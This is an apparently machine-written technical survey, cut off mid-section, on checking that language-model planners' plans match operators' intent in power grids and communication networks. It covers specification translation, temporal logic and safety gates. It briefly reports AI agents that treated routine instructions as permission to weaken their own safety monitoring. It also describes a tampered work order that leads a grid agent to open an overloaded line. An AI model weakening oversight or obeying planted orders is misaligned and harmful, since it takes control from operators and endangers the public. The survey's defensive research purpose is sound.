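# Checking that an AI planner's actions match the operator's intent in critical infrastructure

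## What it means for a plan to match the operator's intent

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, communication networks, railways, water works and large industrial plants. Operators run these systems around the clock from control rooms. Much of their work is noticing a problem, choosing a remedy and making sure the remedy does not itself cause damage.

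An operator states a goal in ordinary language, and an AI planner chooses an ordered list of actions to achieve it, called a plan. The planner is usually a large language model that can call other software. Before any action reaches the equipment, someone or something has to check that the plan does what the operator meant, which is usually more than the instruction states. For example, an operator who asks for a power line to be taken out of service also expects the other lines to stay within their limits, but rarely says so. Intent here includes those unstated limits.

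### What planners connect to

Without a planner, grid engineers look for remedies largely by hand. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers test possible changes to the network's connections, generation, consumption or battery storage in a simulator. They rely on experience to guide the search and make little use of automated assistants.

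A language-model planner uses the same tools. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) says that in one job such a system may have to handle both text (grid codes, outage reports and vendor manuals) and numerical data, which includes weather forecasts, market signals and readings from SCADA, the system through which a control room monitors and commands remote equipment. It also calls calculation software, especially power-flow solvers, which work out how much power each line carries for a given pattern of generation, demand and open or closed lines.

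Rojas and colleagues want a strict division of labour. The language model interprets the request and picks the tools, a trusted solver does the arithmetic, and a separate gate checks the result against physical and operating limits. They want this because a language model's training rewards plausible text, and a made-up voltage looks exactly like a computed one. The division helps, but it does not make the planner reliable at its job. In their test on grids that had lost a component, an agent built this way fully repaired 17 of 39 cases.

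Most of the direct evidence comes from power grids, but in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) find the same loop of observing, reasoning and acting in proposals for communication networks, vehicles and computing centres. Access to tools raises the stakes in all of these systems, because a sentence from the model can then become a command to a device.

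### How much is advice and how much is action

In the clearest deployed case, the planner only makes recommendations. TenneT, which operates the Dutch high-voltage grid, built GridOptions for part of its 110 kV network, which has little spare capacity and many requests to connect solar parks. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how it works. On the evening before each business day, operators check whether the forecast flows fit the grid's limits. GridOptions looks for ways to rearrange the connections inside nine substations so that power takes less heavily loaded lines. It computes the flows for every permitted arrangement and assembles day-long sequences of arrangements that balance lower line loading against less switching. It sends about 20 to 30 of these sequences to the commercial simulator that TenneT already uses in operations, and the operator compares them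 in a table and chooses. Fairly simple sequences often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%.

TenneT's first deployment was more limited than the full method. The full search took too long, and new, unfamiliar strategies every evening risked overloading the people who had to understand them. So the first deployment runs a fixed shortlist of strategies through the simulator each day, and staff revise the list perhaps once a month after reviewing new candidates with the operators.

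*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), co-written by the lead author of the GridOptions paper, calls GridOptions the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis written with TenneT, still places it in an "assistance mode", in which information flows only from tool to operator. GridOptions uses search and optimisation, not a language model. It is good evidence that operators will use machine-generated options when the choice stays with them, but much weaker evidence on how to check a plan that a language model wrote.

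Other deployments also tend to leave control with the operator. NESO, the operator of Great Britain's electricity system, counted 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States with partly developed tools of this kind in operation, and said full automation still needs investment. Some newer tools use language models to advise operators. EPRI (2026), the American utilities' research institute, offers a tool that answers plain-English questions about alarms and ranks the urgent ones. In July, Emerson (2026), a maker of plant control systems, announced five agents for power and water plants. Emerson says one of them can work out why a steam turbine's start-up sequence has stalled and recommend a fix, while the operator stays in command. The company is releasing the product in phases.

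Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, classifies five earlier research prototypes that use language models for power grids and marks four of them as executing actions. In three of the four, he found no explicit check on an action's physical consequences before its release. The fourth relied on a sandbox. However, Rojas and colleagues describe two of the four, GridMind and Grid-Agent, as language models wrapped around solvers and simulators, so for these two, executing an action means changing a modelled grid.

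Some systems already act on real equipment automatically, though most are narrower than a general planner. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* mentions AI that isolates faults on the grid and AI that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings without human approval. According to Mussi and colleagues, railway operators are exploring a mode in which software detects a disruption, reschedules the trains and carries out the new schedule while supervisors review its performance.

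Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, sees grid agents moving from analysis towards operational recommendations. The 278 projects that the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026 include an EPRI "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution networks, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Governments have also started to issue guidance. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, explicitly covers language models and AI agents. In SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, Marcus Fowler of the security company Darktrace Federal reads the document as urging caution about safety decisions that start from a language model. As of late 2026, control rooms mainly get advice from these systems,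 and almost everything researchers know about checking a language model's actions on a grid comes from simulation.

### A grid with three buses

A small grid with three buses illustrates the distinctions. A bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect. Three identical lines, one between each pair of buses, can each carry at most 70 MW. A generator at bus 1 supplies customers at bus 3, who use 90 MW. Nothing else is connected.

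The power flows along two routes, directly over line 1-3 and through bus 2. The route through bus 2 uses two lines in a row, so it offers twice the opposition to the flow. Power divides in inverse proportion to that opposition. Ignoring losses, 60 MW takes line 1-3 and 30 MW goes through bus 2, and every line is within its limit.

The operator now gives an instruction: take line 1-3 out for maintenance without cutting off any customer. Three plans are on offer.

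- Plan A opens line 1-3, which disconnects it. All 90 MW must now go through bus 2, and both remaining lines are 20 MW over their limit.
- Plan B first starts 30 MW of generation at bus 3, and the generator at bus 1 drops to 60 MW. Then it opens the line. The remaining lines carry 60 MW each.
- Plan C first disconnects 30 MW of customers at bus 3, then opens the line. The remaining lines again carry 60 MW each.

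Plan A is worse than it looks from its overload figure. Mussi and colleagues note that an overloaded line heats and expands until automatic equipment disconnects it. If either remaining line were disconnected this way, every customer at bus 3 would lose power.

Real transmission grids must survive the loss of any one element, a rule engineers call N-1. The example leaves this rule out to keep the arithmetic short enough to do in one's head. The example grid breaks the rule even before either plan is carried out, since an unplanned loss of line 1-3 has exactly the same effect as Plan A. Plan B would also fail in practice, because once it has finished, the loss of one more line would cut bus 3 off from bus 1, and GridOptions discards any arrangement in which a single loss splits the network.

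### The chain from intent to physical effect

Four steps separate what the operator wants from what the equipment does, and each can go wrong even when the other three work correctly. First, the intent becomes a specification precise enough for a machine to check. The planner then produces a plan that should satisfy the specification. Software turns the plan into commands, which are the actions. Finally, the commands change the state of the physical grid.

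The usual error in turning intent into a specification is to leave something out. Suppose the specification for the three-bus job reads "line 1-3 open, no line above 70 MW". This omits the clause about customers, so Plan C satisfies the specification. Language models often do this translation, and they do it badly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites one benchmark on which only 24.8–34.2% of translations into a formal planning language kept the meaning. An AI can also read a meaning into an instruction that nobody intended. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that AI agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an ABC News story carried by The Pulse of NH.

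Even when the specification is complete, the planner can propose a plan that violates it, as with Plan A. Rafy gives a worse example, in which the agent receives a tampered work order to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The agent's command has the right format and names a real line, so software that checks only the form of commands will accept it. But opening that line may shift its power onto lines that cannot carry it, or split the network.

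A good plan can still fail at the third step, from plan to action. In Plan B, the generator at bus 3 might fail to start. If the software sends the next command anyway, the grid gets Plan A even though the operator approved Plan B. Sending a command to the wrong switch is also an error at this step.

The last step, from action to effect, can fail even when the commands are right, because the grid may differ from what everyone believes about it. For example, if the generator at bus 3 starts but delivers 15 MW instead of 30, the two remaining lines carry 75 MW each, and the plan overloads them. Xia tests several such errors in a simulated distribution network, including a solar installation recorded on the wrong phase of a line and a voltage-supporting device recorded as off while it was running. Both are clerical mistakes that involve no attacker.

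A check can find only errors that arise between the two points in the chain that it compares. For example, comparing the plan with the specification will not reveal that the specification omits the customers. A digital twin, a computer model of the real network kept current with measurements, predicts the effects of an action, but errors in the measurements carry over into its predictions.

### Safe plans and faithful plans

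A safe plan breaks no limit, and a faithful plan also does what the operator asked in a way the operator would accept. Of the three plans, only B is faithful. Plan C is safe for the lines but violates the instruction outright. A fourth plan, doing nothing, would also be safe but would not carry out the instruction.

| Plan | Final flow on lines 1-2 and 2-3 | All lines within 70 MW | Line 1-3 out of service | No customer disconnected by the plan |
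|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open the line | 90 MW | No | Yes | Yes |
| B: generate, then open | 60 MW | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C: disconnect customers, then open | 60 MW | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do nothing | 30 MW | Yes | No | Yes |

Plans B and C leave the same flows on every line, so no calculation of line loading, however accurate, can distinguish them. Detecting the difference requires a check that uses what the operator said about customers.

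Existing gates mostly test for safety in the narrow sense. The one in Rafy's study releases an action if the predicted grid stays connected, lines and generators stay within limits, and the amount of disconnected demand stays within a fixed budget. Plan C passes this test whenever 30 MW fits the budget. Rafy acknowledges that a monitor of consequences cannot determine whether the operator's objective is legitimate. Xia's safety condition is narrower still. It checks only that every voltage after a request lies within 5% of its nominal value, not whether the request serves the operator's purpose.

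Part of the check has to change with the instruction, because the same action can be faithful to one instruction and violate another. For this job, operators could make safety and faithfulness coincide by writing "no disconnection" into the limits. But disconnecting customers is sometimes the right remedy, which is why Rafy's set of permitted commands includes it.

### The formal question

Dantas and colleagues define a plan as a finite sequence of actions, π = (a₁, …, aₙ), and a property φ as a statement in a formal language about what must hold as the plan runs. They ask whether π satisfies φ, written π ⊨ φ.

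To answer it, one follows the plan through the states that it produces. Call the grid's starting state s₀. Action a₁ leads to s₁, a₂ leads to s₂, and so on up to sₙ. The plan satisfies φ if this sequence of states and actions does. For the three-bus job, φ joins three requirements:

- in every state from s₀ to sₙ, no line carries more than 70 MW;
- in every state from s₀ to sₙ, the customers at bus 3 receive their full 90 MW;
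- in the final state sₙ, line 1-3 is open.

The words "in every state" matter because a plan can fail before it reaches an acceptable final state. If the two steps of Plan B are reversed, the line opens before the generator starts. The final state is the same and meets all three requirements, but the reversed plan fails because both remaining lines carry 90 MW between the two steps. Rules about order and duration are very common in this kind of work, so Dantas and colleagues define safety properties in temporal logic, a formal language designed to express terms such as "never" and "only after".

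The check can happen before, during or after execution. Dantas and colleagues divide the work into obtaining φ from what people say, deciding whether π satisfies φ, and intervening when it doesn't. They searched the literature from 2022 to 2026 and concluded that no system yet gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for a language-model agent's whole task.

A correct proof that π ⊨ φ shows only that the plan satisfies φ in the states a model predicts. It assumes the first and last links of the chain, which are that φ accurately expresses the operator's intent and that the real grid will pass through the predicted states. Either assumption may be wrong.

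### Unsafe approvals and false rejections

Any check that answers yes or no can be wrong in two directions. It can approve an action that is in truth unsafe, or reject one that is in truth safe. Xia measures both as rates:

- the unsafe-approval rate is the number of unsafe actions approved, divided by the number of all unsafe actions;
- the false-rejection rate is the number of safe actions rejected, divided by the number of all safe actions.

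Neither rate is very informative alone, because a gate that rejects everything has an unsafe-approval rate of zero and a false-rejection rate of 100%. Designers usually balance the two by adding a margin. If a gate for the three-bus grid requires 20% headroom on every line, its working limit falls from 70 MW to 56 MW, and it blocks Plan B, whose lines carry 60 MW. With no margin, the gate approves Plan B even when the generator is about to fall short. False rejections are also harmful because they use up time. Mussi and colleagues describe a last moment at which a remedy can start and still take effect in time, and a gate that wrongly blocks the remedy leaves less time before that moment.

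Published percentages often use different denominators. Rafy ran 1,000 simulated trials, half of them under attack, in which a random generator stood in for the language model and proposed 461 unsafe actions. With no check in place, all 461 went through. That is an unsafe execution rate of 46.1% across all trials and 84.2% across the attacked trials. The unsafe-approval rate, which counts only unsafe actions, is 100%. A filter that looked for suspicious phrases in the prompt let 250 unsafe actions through, which is 25.0% of all trials and about 54% of the unsafe actions. The 54% figure describes the filter better, because the 25.0% figure would fall if the generator proposed fewer unsafe actions.

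Both rates also depend on what counts as unsafe. Approving Plan C is correct if the property covers only line limits, but it is an error if the property also includes the operator's condition about customers. A gate can therefore have an unsafe-approval rate of zero and still release plans that the operator did not want.

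## Turning an instruction into a specification that can be checked

A gate cannot use the three-bus instruction, "take line 1-3 out for maintenance without cutting off any customer", until the instruction is translated into conditions that software can evaluate. Few operators are trained to write such conditions, so researchers have turned to language models to write them.

### From a sentence to a formula

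The model first matches the words of the instruction to entries in the grid model. "Line 1-3" becomes the identifier of one line, "out" becomes the state "open", and "any customer" becomes a list of loads, which here has one entry, the 90 MW load at bus 3.

Then it adds the limits that the operator left unsaid. The 70 MW rating isn't in the instruction, but an engineering database will usually have it. Filling other gaps takes judgement. *Bridging Language Models and Formal Methods for Intent-Driven Optical Network Design* (Bekri, Abane and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that designs optical networks from plain-language requests. If a user asks for "high-availability" connections, the system searches telecommunications standards and may add a requirement for 1+1 protection, which duplicates the working fibre. That is a sensible reading of the phrase, but it adds an expensive requirement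 that the user never stated.

In the last step, the model writes everything in temporal logic, a formal language. Only two operators are needed here. F ("finally") means that a condition holds in at least one state of the run, and G ("globally") means that it holds in every state. The specification joins three clauses, each of which excludes a bad plan that the other two would allow.

| Clause | In temporal logic | What passes if the clause is missing |
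|---|---|---|
| Eventually line 1-3 is open | F (line 1-3 open) | Doing nothing |
| No customer is ever disconnected | G (supply at bus 3 = 90 MW) | Plan C |
| No line ever exceeds 70 MW | G (flow ≤ 70 MW on every line) | Plan A |

If the model leaves out the clause about customers, Plan C passes, because no line ever exceeds 70 MW and line 1-3 ends up open. Between the plan's two steps, line 1-3 carries only 40 MW and the others 20 MW each. With the clause restored, the plan fails at its first step, when the supply at bus 3 drops to 60 MW.

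Even the full version is too weak, because "eventually open" is true of a plan that opens the line and closes it again a second later, while the maintenance crew is on its way. The operator wants the line to stay open, which in temporal logic is F G (line 1-3 open), meaning that from some point on the line is open in every state. Both formulas are grammatical and look right at a glance.

Some systems use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits a task into two files. The domain file lists the types of object, their possible properties and the available actions, including what each action requires and changes. The problem file lists the actual objects, their starting state and the goal. In basic PDDL the goal describes only the final state, so a goal of "customers connected" would allow a plan that disconnects customers and reconnects them before the end. A rule that must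 hold throughout the plan therefore has to go into the requirements of the actions.

Communication networks often use a simpler specification, a policy schema with fixed fields. *NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) reduces each request to a subject, an action, an object and a condition. A request to let the engineering department's machines reach a file server during business hours fits these fields neatly, but a rule about the order of several switching steps would not.

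Bekri and colleagues chain several of these forms. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrites the request to fit a fixed sentence pattern in which, for example, a budget must be a dollar figure. A parser rejects anything that does not fit, and the model then writes the PDDL problem file. Experts supply the domain file, which has 12 properties and 8 actions and stays fixed. A solver searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

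Their showcase request was for three sites, a budget of $1.5 million, delays of at most 10 milliseconds and at least three geographically separate fibre paths between each pair of sites. The solver returned a 16-step plan costing $1.4 million, and Bekri and colleagues report that it met every constraint, including redundancy. But the plan has only three fibre-laying steps, apparently one for each pair of sites. Unless a step lays more than one route, each pair has only two separate paths, one direct and one through the third site. It looks as though the requirement for three paths was never passed to the solver, which then proved the plan correct without checking it.

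### Well-formed and correct

A specification can fail to describe the task even if a parser confirms that it is grammatically correct and a solver confirms that some plan satisfies it.

The low translation scores that Dantas and colleagues cite come from Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark for turning task descriptions into PDDL problem files. GPT-4o wrote valid files 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its files were correct, meaning equivalent to a reference file. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. These results are dated, since GPT-4o is several generations old, and the benchmark covers only three classical planning domains, as *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out.

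Later models do much better on the narrower task of translating only the goal, not the starting state. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models from 2025 a domain file, a list of objects and 90 goals for planning puzzles and video games. Employees of the authors' company wrote the goals in everyday language. The models translated 92–96% of them correctly.

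Half of those goals could not be expressed in the vocabulary of the domain file, so the correct response was to decline. Each model wrongly wrote a formula for two to four of these 45 goals. The models made many more such errors with an earlier prompt, before the team added examples of why a goal might be inexpressible. A grid translator could fail in the same way. If the domain file has no term for a customer's supply, a model that always produces a formula will leave the customers out.

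For whole problem files, passing automated checks still does not reliably show that a file matches what was intended. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested each draft with a parser, a planner, a plan validator and a language-model critic, and allowed two rounds of repair. Files that passed all these checks often did not match the reference file. Most of the runs used GPT-4.1-mini, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because in most of the domains the comparison counts a correct file as a mismatch if its facts were chosen differently.

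The most demanding test of 2026 models comes from software. Verus is a tool that proves that a program written in Rust meets a formal specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 581 competition programming problems and asked them to write the specification instead of the program. Each specification had to accept valid inputs and correct answers and reject invalid inputs and wrong answers, on an average of more than 200 test cases per problem. Many of the cases came from contestants who had been trying to break each other's programs.

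Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models, which often wrote code that did not compile, passed every test on 21.5–25.5%. Each attempt had a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes. Stronger models have come out since the study appeared in May, so the best current score is probably higher.

Many of the failures resemble the missing customer clause. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted all the valid cases on 76.6% of the problems. That figure includes nearly a fifth of all the problems, where the specification's only fault was that it also accepted at least one invalid case. The model could usually solve the problems it failed to specify. When Agarwal and colleagues asked it to write programs for 187 of them, it solved 153.

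*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined model-written specifications that Verus had already accepted together with a program and a proof. Only 42.3% passed all three further checks, which looked for empty specifications, ran test cases and compared the specification with a reference. In one example, a function should return a shortest list from a collection. The specification fixes the length of the answer but doesn't require the answer to come from the collection, so given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it accepts [9]. The 42.3% figure is somewhat pessimistic, since failing to prove two specifications equivalent does not show that they differ.

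It is hard to say how far these rates apply to a control room, because a switching instruction is logically simpler than a competition problem but leaves much more unstated.

### Why only the operator can confirm a specification

Better models will lower these error rates, but no program can certify that a specification is right. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) explains that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. Tests can check a program against a specification, but no comparable check exists for the specification itself, because the intent is in the user's head.

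His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user expects 1, 2, 3, 4, while another who typed the same words expects 1, 3, 4, with the repeated number removed entirely. An algorithm that checks a specification using only those words must return the same result for both users, so it will be wrong for one of them.

The three-bus instruction has the same problem. Suppose that 30 MW of the demand at bus 3 belongs to a factory with a contract that lets the operator interrupt its supply in exchange for a discount. Operators could disagree about whether interrupting it counts as cutting off a customer, and one who thinks it doesn't would be happy with Plan C. A system with access to the contracts and the past year's switching orders could often guess which reading applies, but it would still be a guess, and the operator may not have considered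 the factory at all before seeing a plan that affects it.

Programs can, however, prove that some specifications are wrong. They can detect one that nothing satisfies, or one that everything satisfies. Lahiri also recommends checking a specification against examples. It should accept a known good result, and it should reject the same result after a deliberate change. A specification that fails the first test is too strict, and one that fails the second is too loose. (The literature is confusing here. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it is not too strict, while Agarwal and colleagues call it sound if it is not too loose.)

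Such tests can catch errors that human reviewers miss. In one case, a model wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share, and expert reviewers rated the specification as strong. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists but did not require the result to include every shared element, so an empty result always passed. An automated test of the kind Lahiri describes found the gap. The equivalent for a grid would be a specification that a planner could satisfy by doing nothing, and checking for that takes almost no effort. Finding the missing customer clause takes more work, because someone has to label Plan C as a bad result.

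Reference specifications can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues screened the 762 references in their benchmark, picked out 61 for review and labelled 36 of those as probably defective. Repairing one of the 36 changed the verdict from wrong to correct for 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed against it.

### Catching mistranslations

Because the operator makes the final decision, most remedies try to get more information from the operator without demanding too much time or effort. The obvious way is to ask questions, as two tools do. nl2spec (2023) translates requirements into temporal logic and asks the user about any that are ambiguous. ClarifySTL (2026) uses a similar dialogue for signal temporal logic, a variant for continuously changing quantities such as voltage. Dantas and colleagues give no success rate for either tool, but they report that errors persist after such dialogues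 when a requirement is new or ambiguous, and that no study they reviewed got the error rate below 10% in an open-ended domain.

When a request does not fit the sentence pattern, the optical network system determines whether the model can fix the problem alone, as with a formatting slip, or whether the user has to clarify something, such as the site names. Bekri and colleagues tested this on 60 deliberately flawed requests and 30 good ones. The system caught 58 of the flawed requests and accepted 29 of the good ones.

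Both misses involved requests with a vague limit, such as "reasonable latency". The model dropped the whole clause instead of passing the vague words to the parser, which would have rejected them, and the remaining sentence was well formed. Bekri and colleagues count the system's handling of vague terms as a strength, but in a control room it is a serious weakness, because the result looks the same as if the operator had never asked for a limit. A fixed pattern catches an omission only when the missing part has a required slot.

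Another option is to translate the formula back into plain language and have the operator read it. For the incomplete three-bus specification, the operator would read "line 1-3 ends up open, and no line ever carries more than 70 MW". This is accurate, but the operator has to notice what is missing. Few studies seem to have measured how often people do, and it is discouraging that the expert reviewers overlooked the empty list. Having a second model read the translation instead is not a safe substitute. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that were wrong.

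People may find it easier to judge a concrete case than a rule. TiCoder, a research tool that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs from one request and looks for inputs for which their outputs differ. It shows the user one such input with a proposed output, and the user answers yes, no or undefined. Each answer rules out candidates. In a controlled study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%, and the developers reported less mental effort.

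For the three-bus job, the method would produce two candidate specifications, find a plan that only one of them allows, and show it to the operator: "30 MW of customers at bus 3 lose supply, then line 1-3 opens. Is this acceptable?" An operator can answer that in seconds without reading a formula. But the method depends on the candidates disagreeing. If every candidate omits the customers, the operator will not be asked about them. There is also little evidence for this use, since results in this line of work so far concern self-contained programming functions, as Lahiri acknowledges in the online version of the article.

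The remaining remedy is to have the model translate less. Engineers can write the permanent limits once, including the 70 MW rating and the list of permitted actions, review them carefully, and prevent the model from writing or changing them. Balyo and colleagues' high scores come from a similar division, in which an expert supplies the domain file and the model writes only the goal. Nobody has isolated how much of the improvement over Planetarium is due to this division, since the tasks and models also changed.

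Standing rules cannot cover everything an operator might want, but they can set defaults. A rule that forbids disconnecting customers unless the instruction explicitly permits it would have stopped Plan C even after the translator dropped the clause. The rule would also wrongly reject some plans when the operator does want customers disconnected and the translator misses the permission, but the operator would at least see the refusal and notice the error. The rules also need auditing, as the faulty references in the Verus benchmark show.

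### Intent in communication networks

Network engineers have used "intent" as a technical term for years. RFC 9315, a 2022 document in the series that includes the internet's technical standards, describes an intent as a declarative statement of goals and expected outcomes that does not specify how to achieve them, according to *AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks* (Hossain and Aljoby, 2026). For example, "Guests must not reach the payroll servers" is an intent, and a list of firewall rules is one way to carry it out.

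In a repeating cycle, software translates the intent into a policy, activates it on the equipment, and assures it by measuring whether the network still delivers the outcome and watching for drift. In Hossain and Aljoby's proposed design, a language model writes the policy in a fixed schema, and software sends back any output that does not fit. Before activation, a conflict check compares the new policy with those already in force and refers to the operator any conflicts it cannot resolve.

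NetInspector focuses on that conflict check. It assumes an honest operator who cannot know every standing policy. For example, a policy may block a group of machines called "dorms", and an operator may ask to allow traffic from one particular machine. The request and the policy conflict only if the machine belongs to the group, which the policy text does not show. Language models working from text alone miss many such cases.

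The system therefore keeps the network map, group memberships, access rules and bandwidth limits in a store outside the model. The model can query this store through six tools, including one that lists the members of a group and one that finds the path between two points. It cannot give a verdict until it has retrieved at least one fact. To save time, a filter first removes about 90% of the comparisons by discarding every standing policy that mentions none of the same things as the new one.

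Zhang and colleagues tested this on 2,224 synthetic cases, of which 437 contained a conflict. They reported the share of missed conflicts as about 3%, but their detailed counts show worse performance that depends heavily on the underlying model. The table converts those counts into unsafe-approval and false-rejection rates, treating each conflict as an unsafe request.

| Model | Unsafe approvals, simple prompt | Unsafe approvals, NetInspector | False rejections, NetInspector |
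|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30% | 12% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 15% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 19% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 27% | 5% |

Four of the five models missed far fewer conflicts with the tools than without. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed more, but with the simple prompt it had rejected about a third of the harmless requests. The comparison with other methods is harder to interpret because the paper's abstract attributes a miss rate of 35–48% to fine-tuned language models, its results attribute that rate to older methods, and a table gives 57% for the fine-tuned model.

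In the same table, a conventional classifier missed only 6% of conflicts, far fewer than any language model working without the tools. But when the mix of services in the requests shifted, the F1 score of the system built on that classifier fell from about 0.85 to about 0.55, while NetInspector's stayed above 0.95. F1 combines missed conflicts and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.

The definition of a conflict is itself a specification that can be wrong, and several of the paper's design choices are questionable. The paper gives an example of two traffic flows that have different endpoints but conflict because they share a link. The filter could discard that pair before it reaches the model, unless the two policies name something else in common. One built-in rule adds a group's guaranteed minimum bandwidth to its permitted maximum and reports a conflict if the sum reaches the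 link's capacity. By that rule, a guarantee of 40 Mbps and a cap of 60 Mbps for the same group conflict on a 100 Mbps link. Many engineers would see no conflict, since the group can receive anything between 40 and 60 Mbps.

Zhang and colleagues expect their system to miss more on real networks than on their benchmark. It compares policies two at a time, so it can approve a series of reservations that are each acceptable but together overload a link. Checking a request against 100 policies took between 22 and 107 seconds, depending on the model.

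NetInspector also does little to check the translation itself. It scores translations by how many words they share with a reference. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (Alsamarneh and Alhussein, 2026) shows why that is a poor measure by comparing two switch commands that differ only in the final number. One lets ten devices connect through a port and the other lets only one, yet their overlap score is 0.933 out of 1.

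Their own proposal is to use a model's uncertainty as a warning. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to write commands for one type of Juniper network switch, and had it translate each of 198 requests 5, 10 or 30 times. If p(c) is the share of the K translations that are identical to command c, the uncertainty is

U = −Σ p(c) log p(c) / log K.

U is 0 when all the translations agree and 1 when they all differ. If five translations split three to two, U is about 0.42.

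Ranking requests by U tended to put less accurate translations nearer the top. The rank correlation between uncertainty and accuracy was between −0.25 and −0.40 in most settings, and between −0.52 and −0.59 when the model also received a template of the right command. Five translations worked nearly as well as thirty, so the method needs little compute. An operator with time to review 20 translations a day could reasonably pick the 20 with the highest U.

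The uncertainty score U is a poor guide to whether a particular translation is right. Without the template, only about 20% of the translations matched the reference exactly, yet the model's translations mostly agreed with each other. Its confidence, calculated as 1 − U, differed from its accuracy by 56 to 59 percentage points on average with 30 translations. Larger models may behave differently, and exact matching is a strict standard, but Alsamarneh and Alhussein advise against using U for automatic approval.

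A finer measurement, the model's uncertainty at each word of the command, indicates what to ask the operator. Uncertainty about a value, such as a port number, tended to occur when the request omitted that value, so the operator can supply it. Uncertainty about the command's fixed keywords tended to occur when the description was unclear, in which case the operator should rephrase the request. The correlation for missing values reached 0.85 with the template but was only 0.43–0.54 without it. For unclear descriptions, it was 0.36–0.54 with or without the template.

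Neither measurement detects a mistake that the model makes consistently. If all five translations of the three-bus instruction have the same wording and leave out the customers, U is zero, and the request goes to the bottom of the review list.

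## Checking the whole plan against formal rules

Once a complete plan and a specification exist, software can check the plan against the specification without human judgement. If the specification and the predicted states are right, the check finds every violation, including those a careful reader would overlook.

### Rules over a finite sequence

Computer scientists developed temporal logic for programs that run indefinitely. A plan has a last action, so plan checkers use a version for finite sequences, known as LTLf. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), build it from two basic operators, X and U, and define the familiar F and G from them:

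- X φ ("next") means that there is a following state and φ holds in it.
- φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ holds now or in some later state, and φ holds in every state before that.
- F φ is short for "true U φ".
- G φ is short for ¬F¬φ, meaning that φ never fails.

To check a plan, software lists the states in order and evaluates the formula on the list. The table shows this check for Plan B, which starts the generation at bus 3 before opening line 1-3, and for the same plan with its two steps reversed.

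| State | Plan B: line 1-3 | Plan B: lines 1-2 and 2-3 | Reversed: line 1-3 | Reversed: lines 1-2 and 2-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀, at the start | 60 MW | 30 MW | 60 MW | 30 MW |
| s₁, after one step | 40 MW | 20 MW | open | 90 MW |
| s₂, after both steps | open | 60 MW | open | 60 MW |

Both plans pass a check of s₂ alone. The rule G (flow ≤ 70 MW on every line) applies to all three states, so the reversed plan fails in s₁, and the checker can report that state and the overloaded lines.

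The "until" operator can also express the required order directly:

(line 1-3 closed) U (generation at bus 3 = 30 MW).

Plan B satisfies this rule because the generation arrives in s₁, while the line is still closed. The reversed plan violates it because the line is already open in s₁ and the generation arrives only in s₂. The rule is robust because evaluating it doesn't require calculating a flow, but it permits only one way of doing the job. It would reject a plan in which a factory at bus 3 agreed to reduce its demand, even if the operator were happy with that.

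Some formulas have a different meaning on finite sequences. The formula F G (line 1-3 open) was the remedy for a plan that opens the line and closes it again. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite sequence it means only that the line is open in the last state. This still rejects the open-and-close plan, but the maintenance crew has only just started work when the plan ends. The check doesn't stop a later plan from closing the line, so the operator also needs a lock on the switch that stays in place after the plan ends.

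Checking a finished plan takes little computation. Software evaluates each part of the formula in each state, so the work grows roughly with the number of states times the length of the formula. Finding out whether any sequence satisfies a formula is much harder. That problem is PSPACE-complete, which means nobody knows a fast general method for it, and it is still NP-complete when the sequences have a fixed maximum length, according to *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026). This difference is a good reason to let an unreliable planner search for a plan and have a simple, reliable program check the result.

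### Plan validators

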